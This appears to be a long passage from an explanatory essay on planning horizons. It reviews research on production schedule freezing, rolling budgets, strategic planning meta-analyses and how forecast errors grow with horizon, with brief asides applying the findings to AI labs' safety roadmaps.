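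*Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* compared freezing with holding spare stock of the finished product and with making components only in the quantities each period requires. Freezing reduced both instability and cost the most. But a long freeze leads to poor service and badly matched stocks, according to *Planning and replanning the master production schedule under demand uncertainty*. Meistering and Stadtler (2015) observe that costs and service vary a great deal when stable plans cannot respond to new data.

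Another remedy is to replan less often. *Determination of master production schedule replanning frequency for various forecast window intervals* (Nathan and Venkataraman, 1998) modeled the production schedule of a real paint company with several production lines, many products and limited capacity. The model assumed known demand, and the study varied how far ahead the company looked and how often it replanned. Total cost was lowest when the company looked three months ahead and replanned every two months. The best replanning interval depended on how far ahead the company looked, so a manager who changes one should probably reconsider the other.

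In Zhao and Lee's (1993) simulations of products with several layers of components, less frequent replanning reduced costs and instability and improved service, whether or not demand was certain. Lin and colleagues partly disagree. They checked a cost model against simulations, then used it to study a single product under eight combinations of product structure, forecast error and cost of changes. The length of the freeze generally affected total cost, but the effect of the replanning interval depended on the situation. Even when changes were expensive, a longer freeze with more frequent replanning could be the cheapest choice.

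A firm can replan without changing its next step, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. With a six-week freeze, it can study new orders every Monday and change only its plans beyond the next six weeks. The later plans then reflect the new information, and the review doesn't interrupt people working on the earlier part, as it could without a freeze.

Frequent reviews cannot compensate for a plan that is too short. Lin and colleagues explain that a schedule should cover at least the frozen interval or the full lead time, whichever is longer, plus one replanning interval. If a product takes twelve weeks from buying materials to finished goods and the firm replans every four weeks, the schedule should cover at least sixteen weeks.

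Adjusting these intervals may not help much. Yang and Jacobs (1999), in *Replanning the Master Production Schedule for a Capacity Constrained Job Shop*, found that forecast error, uneven demand, setup time, planned lead time and order size all affected the backlog and stock of a workshop with limited capacity more than the frozen and replanning intervals did.

An AI lab could likewise combine a freeze with frequent reviews. It might protect the next two months of work on a safeguard from routine changes of priority, and revise everything after that each month. It would also need a rule for when to break the freeze. The worst outcome in these simulations is an unfilled order or a warehouse full of unwanted stock, so they are little help in deciding how long to freeze a plan when new information could reveal a serious danger.

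### Rolling budgets in an experiment and in companies

A rolling budget is the financial counterpart of a rolling schedule and covers each month or quarter in detail. Accountants often reserve "rolling forecast" for a coarser version that tracks broad totals instead of every line.

Haka and Krishnan (2005), in *Budget Type and Performance*, compared rolling and annual budgets in a laboratory experiment under high and low uncertainty. According to *Annual budgets and rolling budgets use in UK and Australian firms*, by Bhimani, Sivabalan and colleagues, rolling budgets led to better decisions and higher performance when uncertainty was high, and made less difference when it was low. We would expect this if the benefit comes from fresh figures, since old figures are still good in a stable environment.

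The experiment is the most direct evidence here that rolling budgets improve people's decisions. An experimenter can decide who uses which budget, which rules out the explanation that people with rolling budgets perform better only because better managers prefer them. The experiment is weaker evidence about whole companies, where many people spend time preparing the budget and managers may bargain over the figures for months.

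Surveys cover real companies but give much weaker evidence about cause. Bhimani and colleagues surveyed senior finance staff in 2015 and 2016 and obtained usable answers from 380 firms, 237 in Australia and 143 in the UK. About 95 percent prepared an annual budget and 29 percent a rolling one. Nearly all the firms with a rolling budget also had an annual one.

Of the roughly 100 firms that used both annual and rolling budgets, 75 percent agreed that the two were equally important. However, respondents considered the annual budget more useful for controlling resources, judging managers and business units, and forecasting earnings. They agreed more strongly with using the rolling budget than the annual budget to inform decisions. They valued both highly for general planning.

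Even with rolling budgets, these firms still planned about a year ahead. The average was 51 weeks for firms that budgeted by month and 61 weeks for those that budgeted by quarter. At each update, both groups reconsidered about half a year of figures. Among firms with monthly budgets, those whose own work was less predictable planned less far ahead.

The survey found no significant difference in the adoption of rolling budgets between firms with high and low uncertainty, although adoption should be higher under uncertainty if that is where rolling budgets help most. Firms that had adopted them mostly cited executives' training and the recommendations of experienced people. Among firms that had not, 69 percent agreed that preparing and updating a rolling budget takes too long, while only 34 percent agreed that prediction is too difficult. Uncertain firms may well gain more from a rolling budget,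 but they still have to find the people to prepare it. On average, the work occupied about 13 employees for six days each per quarter, or some 77 working days.

The survey also found that business units with a rolling budget were more satisfied with their annual budget. Perhaps these units use the rolling budget for tasks that the annual budget is poorly suited to, or perhaps units with capable finance departments are more likely to have both budgets and to be satisfied with both. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only 6.8 percent of the firms contacted responded, and respondents were often judging a process they were responsible for.

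Estimates of how many firms use rolling budgets also vary widely. A 2009 survey by Sivabalan and colleagues found that about 65 percent did, more than twice the share that Bhimani and colleagues found later. Bhimani and colleagues gave respondents a strict definition before asking, which may explain part of the difference. A manager who updates a sales forecast every quarter could reasonably answer yes to one survey and no to the other.

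Lorain (2010), in *Should rolling forecasts replace budgets in uncertain environments?*, combined a survey of Spanish companies with interviews at firms that already used rolling forecasts. More than 60 percent of survey respondents said that changes in their environment made accurate budgeting very difficult. The companies interviewed found rolling forecasts very useful for managing cash and making daily decisions, but not as a replacement for budgets in evaluating and motivating people. The sample was small and dated from an economic downturn, but firms in the larger British and Australian survey, which covered calmer years, also used forecasts and budgets for these separate purposes.

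### Should rolling forecasts replace the budget?

Supporters of "Beyond Budgeting", a movement associated with Hope and Fraser's 2003 book of that name, want companies to abandon the traditional annual budget. Wallander called budgeting an "unnecessary evil" in 1999. The critics argue that a budget soon becomes out of date and encourages managers to manipulate their figures. They see rolling forecasts as part of the alternative.

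The first complaint is a good reason to update forecasts, but the second is a reason not to use rolling forecasts as targets. Suppose the bottle firm asks its sales manager in January to sell 10 million bottles by December. By October, the best forecast is 8 million. The factory should plan for 8 million, because the other 2 million bottles would sit unsold in the warehouse. But if the firm also lowers the manager's target to 8 million, the manager meets it despite selling less than promised, and has a reason to forecast low next year. Bhimani and colleagues describe this as shifting the goalposts. The firm can avoid the problem by judging the manager against the January figure and planning production from the October one.

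Labs face the same choice with their safety roadmaps. If Anthropic moved a target date every time its forecast changed, it would always grade itself as on schedule. If it worked only to the original dates, it could give itself a good grade for a safeguard that met its date but came too late. It needs to keep the original dates for grading and use a current forecast to plan the work.

A firm could also drop fixed targets and judge its managers against competitors. But only about 12 percent of the firms in the British and Australian survey had any plans to stop using annual budgets to evaluate performance. The surveys don't show that dropping fixed targets would fail, and the popularity of annual budgets is weak evidence that they work, because firms can keep a bad practice for a long time.

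The few studies of companies that gave up their budgets are more relevant. As Bhimani and colleagues recount, Becker's 2014 study of several such companies found that some later brought their budgets back, for reasons that included changes of management and organizational crises. These companies may have missed something that only a budget provided, or the reform may have depended on a few enthusiasts and ended when they left. Østergren and Stensaker's 2011 study of Beyond Budgeting in practice treats the budget as one of several connected controls. On that view, a company that removes its budget has to redesign the others as well. Case studies like these can trace how a reform unfolded, but without similar companies that kept their budgets, they cannot show whether abandoning them improved performance.

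## Field studies: which horizons firms choose and whether longer ones pay

The British and Australian firms with rolling budgets looked about a year ahead. Strategic plans, which cover decisions such as what to build or which markets to enter, usually extend further. Researchers can't rerun a real company's plan hundreds of times, as they can in a simulation, so they have studied how companies plan and compared those habits with the companies' results. They have learned a fair amount about which horizons firms choose, but much less about which ones firms should choose.

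### Oil companies after the price shocks

Oil companies face the bottle firm's problem on a much larger scale. A field takes years to develop and can produce for decades, but the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and jumped again at the end of the decade. Detailed plans that relied on price forecasts soon lost their value.

Grant (2003), in *Strategic Planning in a Turbulent Environment*, studied how eight of the largest oil companies responded to turbulence. Their strategic plans became shorter and less detailed, with fewer specific actions and more financial targets and statements of general direction. Head offices had once used the plans to decide where to invest, but now used them more to coordinate the separate businesses and hold their managers to targets. Companies made some of their most important decisions outside the planning cycle and wrote them into the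 plan afterwards. Grant calls this arrangement "planned emergence", because head office sets the guidelines and the strategies emerge from the businesses. In his judgment, it helped the companies adapt but produced little innovation or sophisticated analysis.

The companies' plans got shorter, but their commitments did not. Vecchiato's *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments* describes a project that Shell led off the Russian island of Sakhalin. Shell and its Japanese partners signed an agreement with the Russian government in June 1994 and soon began work on the smaller of two fields. They started to develop the larger one, a gas field, in 2003, when they expected to invest about $10 billion. The first gas exports to Japan began in 2009. A five-year plan written when the partners signed the agreement would have ended in 1999, four years before they started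 to develop the larger field.

Shell looked further ahead by using scenarios, which describe several ways the future could turn out. The company tests its decisions against each one instead of relying on a single forecast. It began to use scenarios seriously in 1972, when one of its first six described how a supply disruption could sharply raise oil prices, as happened a year later. The scenarios Shell published in 2008 extended to 2050. A company can therefore shorten the period for which it plans its actions and still think about a much longer one.

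In the Sakhalin project, Shell's scenarios had included the possibility that the Russian government would want a larger share despite the agreement. Shell had also divided the work into two stages, so the first decision did not commit it to the whole cost. In December 2006 the partners agreed to sell just over half of the project to Gazprom, the Russian gas company, for $7.45 billion, and Shell's share fell from 55 to 27.5 percent. Vecchiato treats this as a success for foresight, since Shell kept the government's support and the gas field reached full capacity in 2010. But the case also shows that foreseeing a government's demands is little help to a company that cannot move its gas field to another country.

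Vecchiato compares Shell with Nokia, which had a similar reputation for scanning its industry and drawing up technology roadmaps. He picked the two companies partly because their long-term results were very different. A pair chosen this way can suggest why foresight helps in one case and not another, but it can't be used to estimate how often foresight helps.

### Do firms facing more change plan less far ahead?

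Other large firms also moved towards slightly shorter plans. Kukalis (1988), in *Strategic planning in large US corporations*, found this trend in a survey of 174 American manufacturers, utilities and insurers. In a second survey, of 115 large manufacturers, Kukalis (1991), in *Determinants of Strategic Planning Systems in Large Organizations*, found that firms planned more flexibly as their environments became more complex, with flexibility measured by the planning horizon and the frequency of plan reviews. These results fit the oil companies' experience and Bhimani and colleagues' finding that firms with less predictable work and monthly rolling budgets planned less far ahead.

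Lindsay and Rue's 1980 survey found that firms adopted more complete formal long-range planning as their environments became more complex and unstable. These firms could still have shortened their horizons, because a firm can plan more thoroughly without planning further ahead. For example, it might add a study of competitors and some fallback options to its five-year plan, then shorten the plan to three years.

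Newkirk, Lederer and Johnson (2008) found a more serious exception in *Rapid business and IT change*, a survey of 161 executives responsible for information systems. They expected change to affect how far ahead firms planned new systems, and distinguished business change from change in information technology. Executives who reported more business change had longer horizons, but change in information technology made no detectable difference.

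Lead time is a likely explanation. If a retailer expects to sell mostly online in three years, and a new ordering system takes two years to build, rapid change in its business is a reason to plan further ahead. Change in technology also gives it a reason to plan further ahead, but makes its choice of equipment for year three more likely to be wrong, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. The survey did not test this explanation.

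Newkirk and colleagues suggest that firms may not need to shorten their horizons when their environment changes quickly, but their evidence is indirect. Firms with longer horizons did more planning, and firms that did more planning reported a closer fit between their information systems strategy and their business strategy. A close fit is probably desirable, but it doesn't show that either strategy is good.

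Firms in the same industry also respond differently to the same uncertainty. Javidan (1984), in *The impact of environmental uncertainty on long-range planning practices*, studied American savings and loan associations, which take deposits and make home loans, at a time of extreme uncertainty. The effect on their long-range planning depended strongly on how top managers interpreted the uncertainty. For example, one manager might see a wild swing in interest rates as proof that planning is pointless, and another as a reason to prepare for several rates.

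It is hard to draw a general rule from the surveys because each one measures a different kind of change, and managers' answers partly reflect how they see their situation. On balance, the evidence suggests that firms shorten their plans when the future becomes less predictable, unless a long lead time forces them to look further ahead. Firms' choices don't show which horizons work, since many firms could be making the same mistake.

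### Mintzberg, Ansoff and planning in unstable settings

The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and Igor Ansoff argued bitterly in the early 1990s over whether formal planning helps at all when conditions are unstable. Formal planning here means a regular procedure for analyzing the firm and its surroundings, setting goals, comparing strategies and writing down a plan.

Mintzberg thought that real strategies mostly come from managers trying things, noticing what works and building on it, rather than from formal plans. A strategy is therefore often visible only after the firm has begun to follow it. He favored "logical incrementalism", in which a firm moves in small steps and adjusts as it learns, especially in unstable settings. A formal plan can get in the way because people defend it after the facts have changed. It can also give managers the false impression that they control events.

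Ansoff held that formal planning benefits firms in both stable and unstable settings. Trial and error takes time, and in a fast-moving industry a firm may not survive its first few errors. Suppose the bottle firm's largest customers are considering a switch to aluminum cans. If the firm waits for orders to fall, it learns of the switch with little effort but must then wait three years for a canning plant. It could instead study the question in advance, then choose a site and line up a lender before orders fall, though that work may be wasted.

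Brews and Hunt tried to settle the matter in 1999 with data on the planning practices of 656 firms. They concluded that good planning includes both formal plans and small adjustments, particularly in unstable environments. Instability did not remove the need for formal planning or reverse its association with performance, but firms in unstable environments had better-developed planning abilities and plans that were easier to change. This evidence supports both Ansoff's view that such firms should plan and Mintzberg's view that they need to be able to depart from the plan.

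A single study of this kind can easily mislead, so several researchers have combined the results of many studies in meta-analyses. Boyd's *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) covered 29 samples totaling 2,496 organizations. It found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, and extensive measurement problems in the original studies.

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation was 0.229, which, when squared, means that planning is associated with about 5 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was similar in the public and private sectors, and inside and outside the United States.

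Part of even this modest effect may come from how researchers collected the data. In most of the 31 studies, the measures of planning and performance came from the same source. If cheerful managers rate both highly and gloomy ones rate both poorly, the two will correlate even if planning does nothing. For formal planning in American private firms, with performance defined as success in reaching goals, George and colleagues' model gives an effect of about 0.42 when both measures come from a single source and 0.25 when researchers used several sources. With performance defined as efficiency, the single-source figure is only 0.06. Journals may also prefer to publish positive results. One statistical test found significant evidence of this bias and another did not.

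George and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support Mintzberg's critique. This conclusion is too strong, because the dispute is mainly about organizations in unstable settings, and their analysis did not separate these from organizations in stable ones.

*Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023) did make that comparison, using 183 independent samples, 84 of them analyzed for the first time. According to TU Dresden's short summary, *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), planning was more strongly associated with performance in organizations facing high uncertainty than in those in more stable environments. The association was also stronger in larger firms and in manufacturing. The results varied with how the original studies measured planning and performance.

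This is the best evidence on the dispute, and it supports Ansoff. If planning generally failed in unstable settings, the association should weaken there, but it gets stronger. Mintzberg's defenders could reply that the best-managed firms both write plans and cope well with turbulence, so the plans themselves may contribute little. They could also retreat to the narrower claim that rigid plans fail, which Brews and Hunt's findings support.

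Wolf and Floyd (2013), in *Strategic Planning Research*, cite a large 2006 survey in which only 11 percent of managers were satisfied with the results of strategic planning, although it remained one of the most widely used management tools. They also found that leading academic journals published about four articles a year on the subject from 1980 to 1994, and only one or two a year after that. They attribute the drop partly to Mintzberg's 1994 book on the fall of strategic planning and partly to an early meta-analysis that seemed to have answered the main question.

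### Whether longer plans pay

Most of this research compares firms that plan formally with firms that don't, and a formal plan can cover one year or twenty. George and colleagues examined how formal, thorough and participatory the planning was, but not how far ahead it extended. Brews and Hunt found that firms needed at least four years of formal planning before it was associated with better performance. But this is how long a firm had been planning, so four one-year plans written in succession would count. The delay may mean that planning takes practice. It could equally arise because firms that don't benefit from planning give it up before the fourth year.

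*Strategic planning in smaller enterprises* (2006) tested whether the length of plans matters in a representative sample of 290 small Austrian firms. It considered together how far ahead a firm planned, how formal its planning was, how often it checked progress and which planning tools it used. Only formality made a firm significantly more likely to belong to the group of growing firms, while planning further ahead did not.

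A small firm should probably write its plan down before it worries about making the plan longer. But the result doesn't show that horizons are irrelevant. The study sorted firms into two groups and measured success by employee growth, so a firm that doubled its profits with the same staff would not count as growing. The average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose half the firms need three years to expand and earn 2 percentage points more if they plan five years ahead. The other half can expand in a month and lose 2 points by spending time on forecasts they never use. A researcher who pools all the firms will find that long plans have no effect on average, even though the length of the plan matters to every firm.

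Operations theory predicts something like this, because the horizon a firm needs depends on its costs, its lead times and what it considers possible. Kukalis likewise found general support in the 1991 survey for the view that a planning system has to suit the firm's situation to be effective. Studying whether firms plan at least as far ahead as their longest lead time would be more useful than testing again whether five-year plans outperform three-year plans.

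Even a clear correlation between long plans and high profits would be hard to interpret, because success may lead firms to plan further ahead (reverse causation). A firm that may miss next month's payroll can't plan for the next decade as easily as one with money in the bank and three years of orders. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, call this the "deep pockets" problem. They cite a 2010 study by Souder and Shaver, which found that organizations short of cash were less likely to invest in long-term projects. Reverse causation also affects the Austrian result on formality, since a firm about to expand often needs a loan, and banks usually ask for a written plan. It is less of a concern for the result on horizons, because deep pockets would tend to create a link between long plans and growth, and the study found none.

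Failed companies do not answer questionnaires, so surveys can also suffer from survivor bias. In an invented example, long plans lead firms to make large bets, and a firm that fails loses everything.

| | Long plans | Short plans |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that fail | 30 | 5 |
| Average return of the survivors | 12% | 8% |
| Average return of all the firms | −21.6% | 2.6% |

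A researcher who studies only the surviving firms will see returns of 12 percent for long plans and 8 percent for short ones, and will recommend long plans. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to choose the firms first and then follow them, including the ones that disappear. Capon, Farley and Hulbert partly did this in an article also called *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*. They returned to an earlier study of planning in Fortune 500 manufacturers, which Boyd's meta-analysis had omitted, and examined performance and survival over a longer period. They found a small positive relationship between planning and performance that persisted. This gives some support to planning in general, but the sample leaves out companies that failed before they could enter the Fortune 500.

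The same difficulty applies to the leading AI labs, which placed very large early orders for computing power. To judge whether these long commitments made them successful, we would also need to count the companies that made similar bets and ran out of money, and those that made smaller bets and stayed in business without becoming famous.

Researchers also have trouble measuring the horizon itself. Newkirk and colleagues used several questions each for business change, technological change and the fit between strategies, but only one for the planning horizon. A director of the bottle firm might truthfully answer five years if thinking of the strategic plan, ten if thinking of the loan, or six months if thinking of the night shift. Odd answers tend to average out across several questions, but with only one question they affect the results directly.

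Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker. If only half of the variation in managers' answers reflects real differences in their horizons, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.21. Researchers lose more information when they reduce a measure such as growth to two categories. If growth follows a bell curve and they split the firms at the middle, the correlation falls by about another fifth. Hamann and colleagues corrected for both problems, but such corrections can't recover firms' horizons if the original questions didn't ask about them clearly.

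Job advertisements offer another way to measure planning horizons. Whittington, Yakis-Douglas and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic planners in more turbulent times*, used them to examine how strategic planners' jobs changed between 1960 and 2003, including the jobs' "temporal range". Because employers wrote the advertisements at the time, hindsight could not have influenced them. However, they record what employers wanted planners to do, and a company may advertise for a long-range planner but assign that person mostly short-term work, such as quarterly budgets.

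### Paying managers for long-term results

An experiment would avoid most of these difficulties, but few companies would let a researcher set their horizons at random. Flammer and Bansal used shareholder votes instead. In some American companies, shareholders vote on proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results, for example by paying them in shares they cannot sell for some years. A company where such a proposal gets 50.1 percent of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9 percent. The result of such a close vote is nearly random, so differences that appear afterwards are probably effects of the vote.

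On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal for long-term incentives narrowly passed gained 1.14 percent relative to shares in companies where one narrowly failed, after allowing for general market movements. The gain appears to have been justified by later profits. Operating performance fell slightly in the first year after the vote, but profits rose after two years, so anyone who measured only the first year would have concluded that long-term incentives do harm.

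The companies also spent more on research and development, obtained more patents, and received more citations for each patent. More of their patents were either great successes or failures, and more were in fields new to the company. Their ratings for how they treated employees and the environment improved as well. We would expect this pattern if managers had previously rejected projects with early costs and late benefits. Flammer and Bansal cite a 2005 survey in which 78 percent of executives said they would give up a project worth more than it cost if it made the company miss its quarterly earnings target.

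This is much stronger causal evidence than the surveys provide, but it is about incentives, not the length of plans. An executive whose shares unlock in five years might write a five-year plan, or might keep a one-year plan and stop canceling good research at the end of each quarter. The companies also resembled large American public companies with activist shareholders, and Flammer and Bansal warn against extending the results to companies without such shareholders. A founder-controlled lab may not have managers who are more impatient than its owners would like. It may even have the opposite problem, if the founders care more about the distant future than investors do.

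Flammer and Bansal also consider how a long-term orientation could hurt a company. If a company fixes its research budget for five years, it may regret that when conditions change. As with the bottle factory, the company loses because it commits early, not because it looks far ahead. It could consider all five years from the start and still leave the later budgets open. Similarly, an AI lab could judge a safety team by whether its safeguard still works two years later, without deciding today what the team will work on next year.

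## Track records: how errors grow with the horizon

The bottle firm's directors believe that their sales department can predict demand fairly well for one year. To check this, they would have to find the department's old forecasts, sort them by horizon, and compare them with actual sales. Researchers have made similar comparisons for managers' forecasts, technology costs, inventions, world politics and large construction projects. Errors usually grow with the horizon, but at very different rates. The results also depend heavily on who picked the forecasts and what counted as a correct one.

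### Managers' forecasts of their own firms

Business owners can struggle to forecast their sales even three months ahead. Innovation Growth Lab's *Business Growth*, a page of research summaries, describes a study in which 7,463 American entrepreneurs forecast their sales for the next three months and had an incentive to be accurate. Only 13 percent came within 10 percent of their actual sales, according to data from a payment processing firm.

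Random scatter contributed much more to the errors than optimism did. It accounted for 92.7 percent of the average squared error, and bias, a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, accounted for the other 7.3 percent. Removing all the bias would have reduced the typical error by less than 4 percent.

*Surveying Business Uncertainty* (2019) describes a monthly survey that covers about 1,750 American firms. Executives give five possible outcomes for their firm's sales growth, employment and investment over the next year, with a probability for each. Expected growth predicted actual growth well. Executives who were less certain made larger errors and later revised their forecasts more. The directors of the bottle firm can therefore treat a wide range as a warning, but a narrow range doesn't guarantee a small error, because managers tend to make their ranges too narrow.

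In both studies the researchers set the questions, so managers couldn't pick the easy ones. But the two studies measure different things in different firms, so they can't show how errors grow between three months and a year.

Companies also publish targets for three to five years ahead. Di Martino (2019), in *How Do Investors Perceive Long-Term Growth Targets and Forecast Horizons*, collected 224 strategic plans with growth targets from listed Italian companies. Of these plans, 131 covered more than three years. Investors reacted less favorably to the longer plans, though they still found the growth targets in them credible. The study measured how share prices reacted, not whether the companies met their targets, so it is not evidence that long plans fail.

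Old plans are also hard to score fairly. Di Martino found fewer than ten plans for each year from 2002 to 2008 because companies had updated their websites with newer material, so a score based only on the plans still online could suffer from survivor bias.

### When a trend continues

Technology costs allow a cleaner test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used yearly cost figures for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and projected it forward, producing 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. They made every forecast the data allowed, so they could not leave out the bad ones.

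In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average from today's cost. If we measure variance in units of one year's shock, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

τ + τ²/m

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks. Each year adds one, and the variances of independent shocks add up. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m changes has a variance of 1/m, and a mistake in the trend repeats every year, so a trend that is too steep by 1 percentage point puts the forecast off by about 1 point after one year and 5 points after five. This error grows in proportion to τ, so its variance grows in proportion to τ². The table shows the result for a trend estimated from six yearly changes. The typical error is the square root of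 the total variance.

| Years ahead | New shocks | Wrong trend | Total variance | Typical error (× yearly noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 9.3 |

The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10 percent a year, with yearly noise of about 15 percent. If a module costs 100 today, a forecaster using data on six yearly changes would predict 61 in five years. A typical error could put the actual cost as low as 39 or as high as 96, so the forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall but not that it will halve.

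A longer history reduces only the error in estimating the trend, so it helps most with distant forecasts. With 33 yearly changes instead of six, the typical error falls from 3.0 to 2.4 at five years and from 9.3 to 5.7 at twenty.

Real forecasts do worse than the table suggests. The forecaster has to estimate the yearly noise as well as the trend, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.67 when m is six. Shocks also tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Even after allowing for the estimated noise, Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the basic model predicts, but they could match the errors well once they included this persistence.

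Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, yearly noise is about 10 percent for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year, and about 40 percent for one whose cost falls by about 40 percent a year. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress is a reason to expect large forecast errors.

### When the trend changes

The formula assumes that the trend stays the same, and a change adds an error that neither term covers. Suppose a technology's cost has been falling by 10 percent a year, with yearly noise of 10 percent, and starts to fall by 20 percent a year. The forecast error will grow by about 10 points a year, reaching about 50 points after five years, while the formula gives a typical error of only 30 points. After such a change, a longer history makes the forecast worse, because it contains more of the old trend and the forecaster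 takes longer to notice the new one. If the trend keeps drifting, squared errors can grow even faster than τ².

Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks, so the errors they measured reflect the breaks too. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. However, they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so the remaining 53 probably make trends look more reliable than they are.

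### Whether an invention will arrive, and when

A technology that doesn't exist yet has no cost trend to extrapolate, so forecasters have to rely more on judgment. Reviews of their old predictions give very different scores. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gave forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found success rates of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. The military forecasts looked about 25 years ahead, so it is surprising that they scored higher than the forecasts of ten years or less.

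Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast distance from the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2005 had to be right to within a year and a half, and one for 2020 to within six years. Long forecasts did worse despite the wider margin. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology was available by 2020, so a forecast from 1996 was correct even if the device appeared in 1998. They counted a technology as available if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They also gave partial credit.

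Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This matters to a lab that must decide when a safeguard has to be ready, because an expert who is right that a dangerous ability is coming may still get the date wrong by several years.

The choice of forecasts also helped Kott and Perconti's score. The two, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel, left out those too vague to judge, and removed the original caveats. Ten senior Army scientists then scored them. Some of the statements contradict each other. One source predicted that lasers would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others predicted that a laser on a combat aircraft could destroy another aircraft. A general who read all three sources in 1999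 wouldn't have known what to buy, but at least one of the two predictions was likely to score well.

Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast, although they consider such misses as serious as false predictions. They did judge, however, that 72 of the 81 statements pointed to research that had made significant progress and was still active. Those forecasts would have helped someone choose research topics for the next two decades, but not someone who needed to know when a particular weapon would be ready.

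Forecasts about information (sensors, cyber warfare and command systems) scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for forecasts about physical effects (weapons, protection and vehicles). Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap. A panel reviewed 100 forecasts about the rest of the century that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967, and judged fewer than half of them good and timely. For computers and communications, the figure was about 80 percent. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends that computing already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

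Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be more generous than a panel would be. According to the blog Andy Hinesight, the futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78 percent of his predictions were exactly right and 3 percent were wrong.

A study can mark a forecast wrong even when its number is close. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a study the grantmaker commissioned to follow up on Fye and colleagues' work. The follow-up treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, someone predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, but the study marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Open Philanthropy concluded that old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from, partly because many are vague and few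 come with probabilities. There is also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was difficult to make.

### Political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing precise questions in advance and asking for probabilities. One of his measures is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

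In Tetlock's 2005 book, experts' forecasts were slightly less accurate at longer horizons. For forecasts one or two years ahead, experts' probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. For longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead, the difference was about 16 points. Experts predicted roughly 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizon and 13 percent at the longer one. People often cite the book as proof that expert predictions decline to chance after five years, but as Open Philanthropy points out, the decline it reports is much smaller.

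In Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. How far ahead an organization can usefully forecast therefore depends partly on who makes its forecasts.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined much longer horizons. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about border changes. On the fitted lines, non-specialists' average error score rose from about 0.04 at five years to 0.08 at 25 years for nuclear questions, and from about 0.055 to 0.155 for border questions.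 Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

Part of this rise comes from the questions themselves, since more borders change in 25 years than in five. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years. Someone who had known that rate in 1997 and given every border a 22.5 percent chance of changing would have scored 0.17. The actual forecasters did slightly better, so they still had some skill at 25 years.

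Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They say they found predictability because they asked easy questions in a calm period. Their results show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but they are a poor guide to fast-changing subjects.

Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people who estimated a risk of at least 10 percent for the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. An organization makes the same mistake if it extends its plan from five years to ten but barely changes its estimate of the risk.

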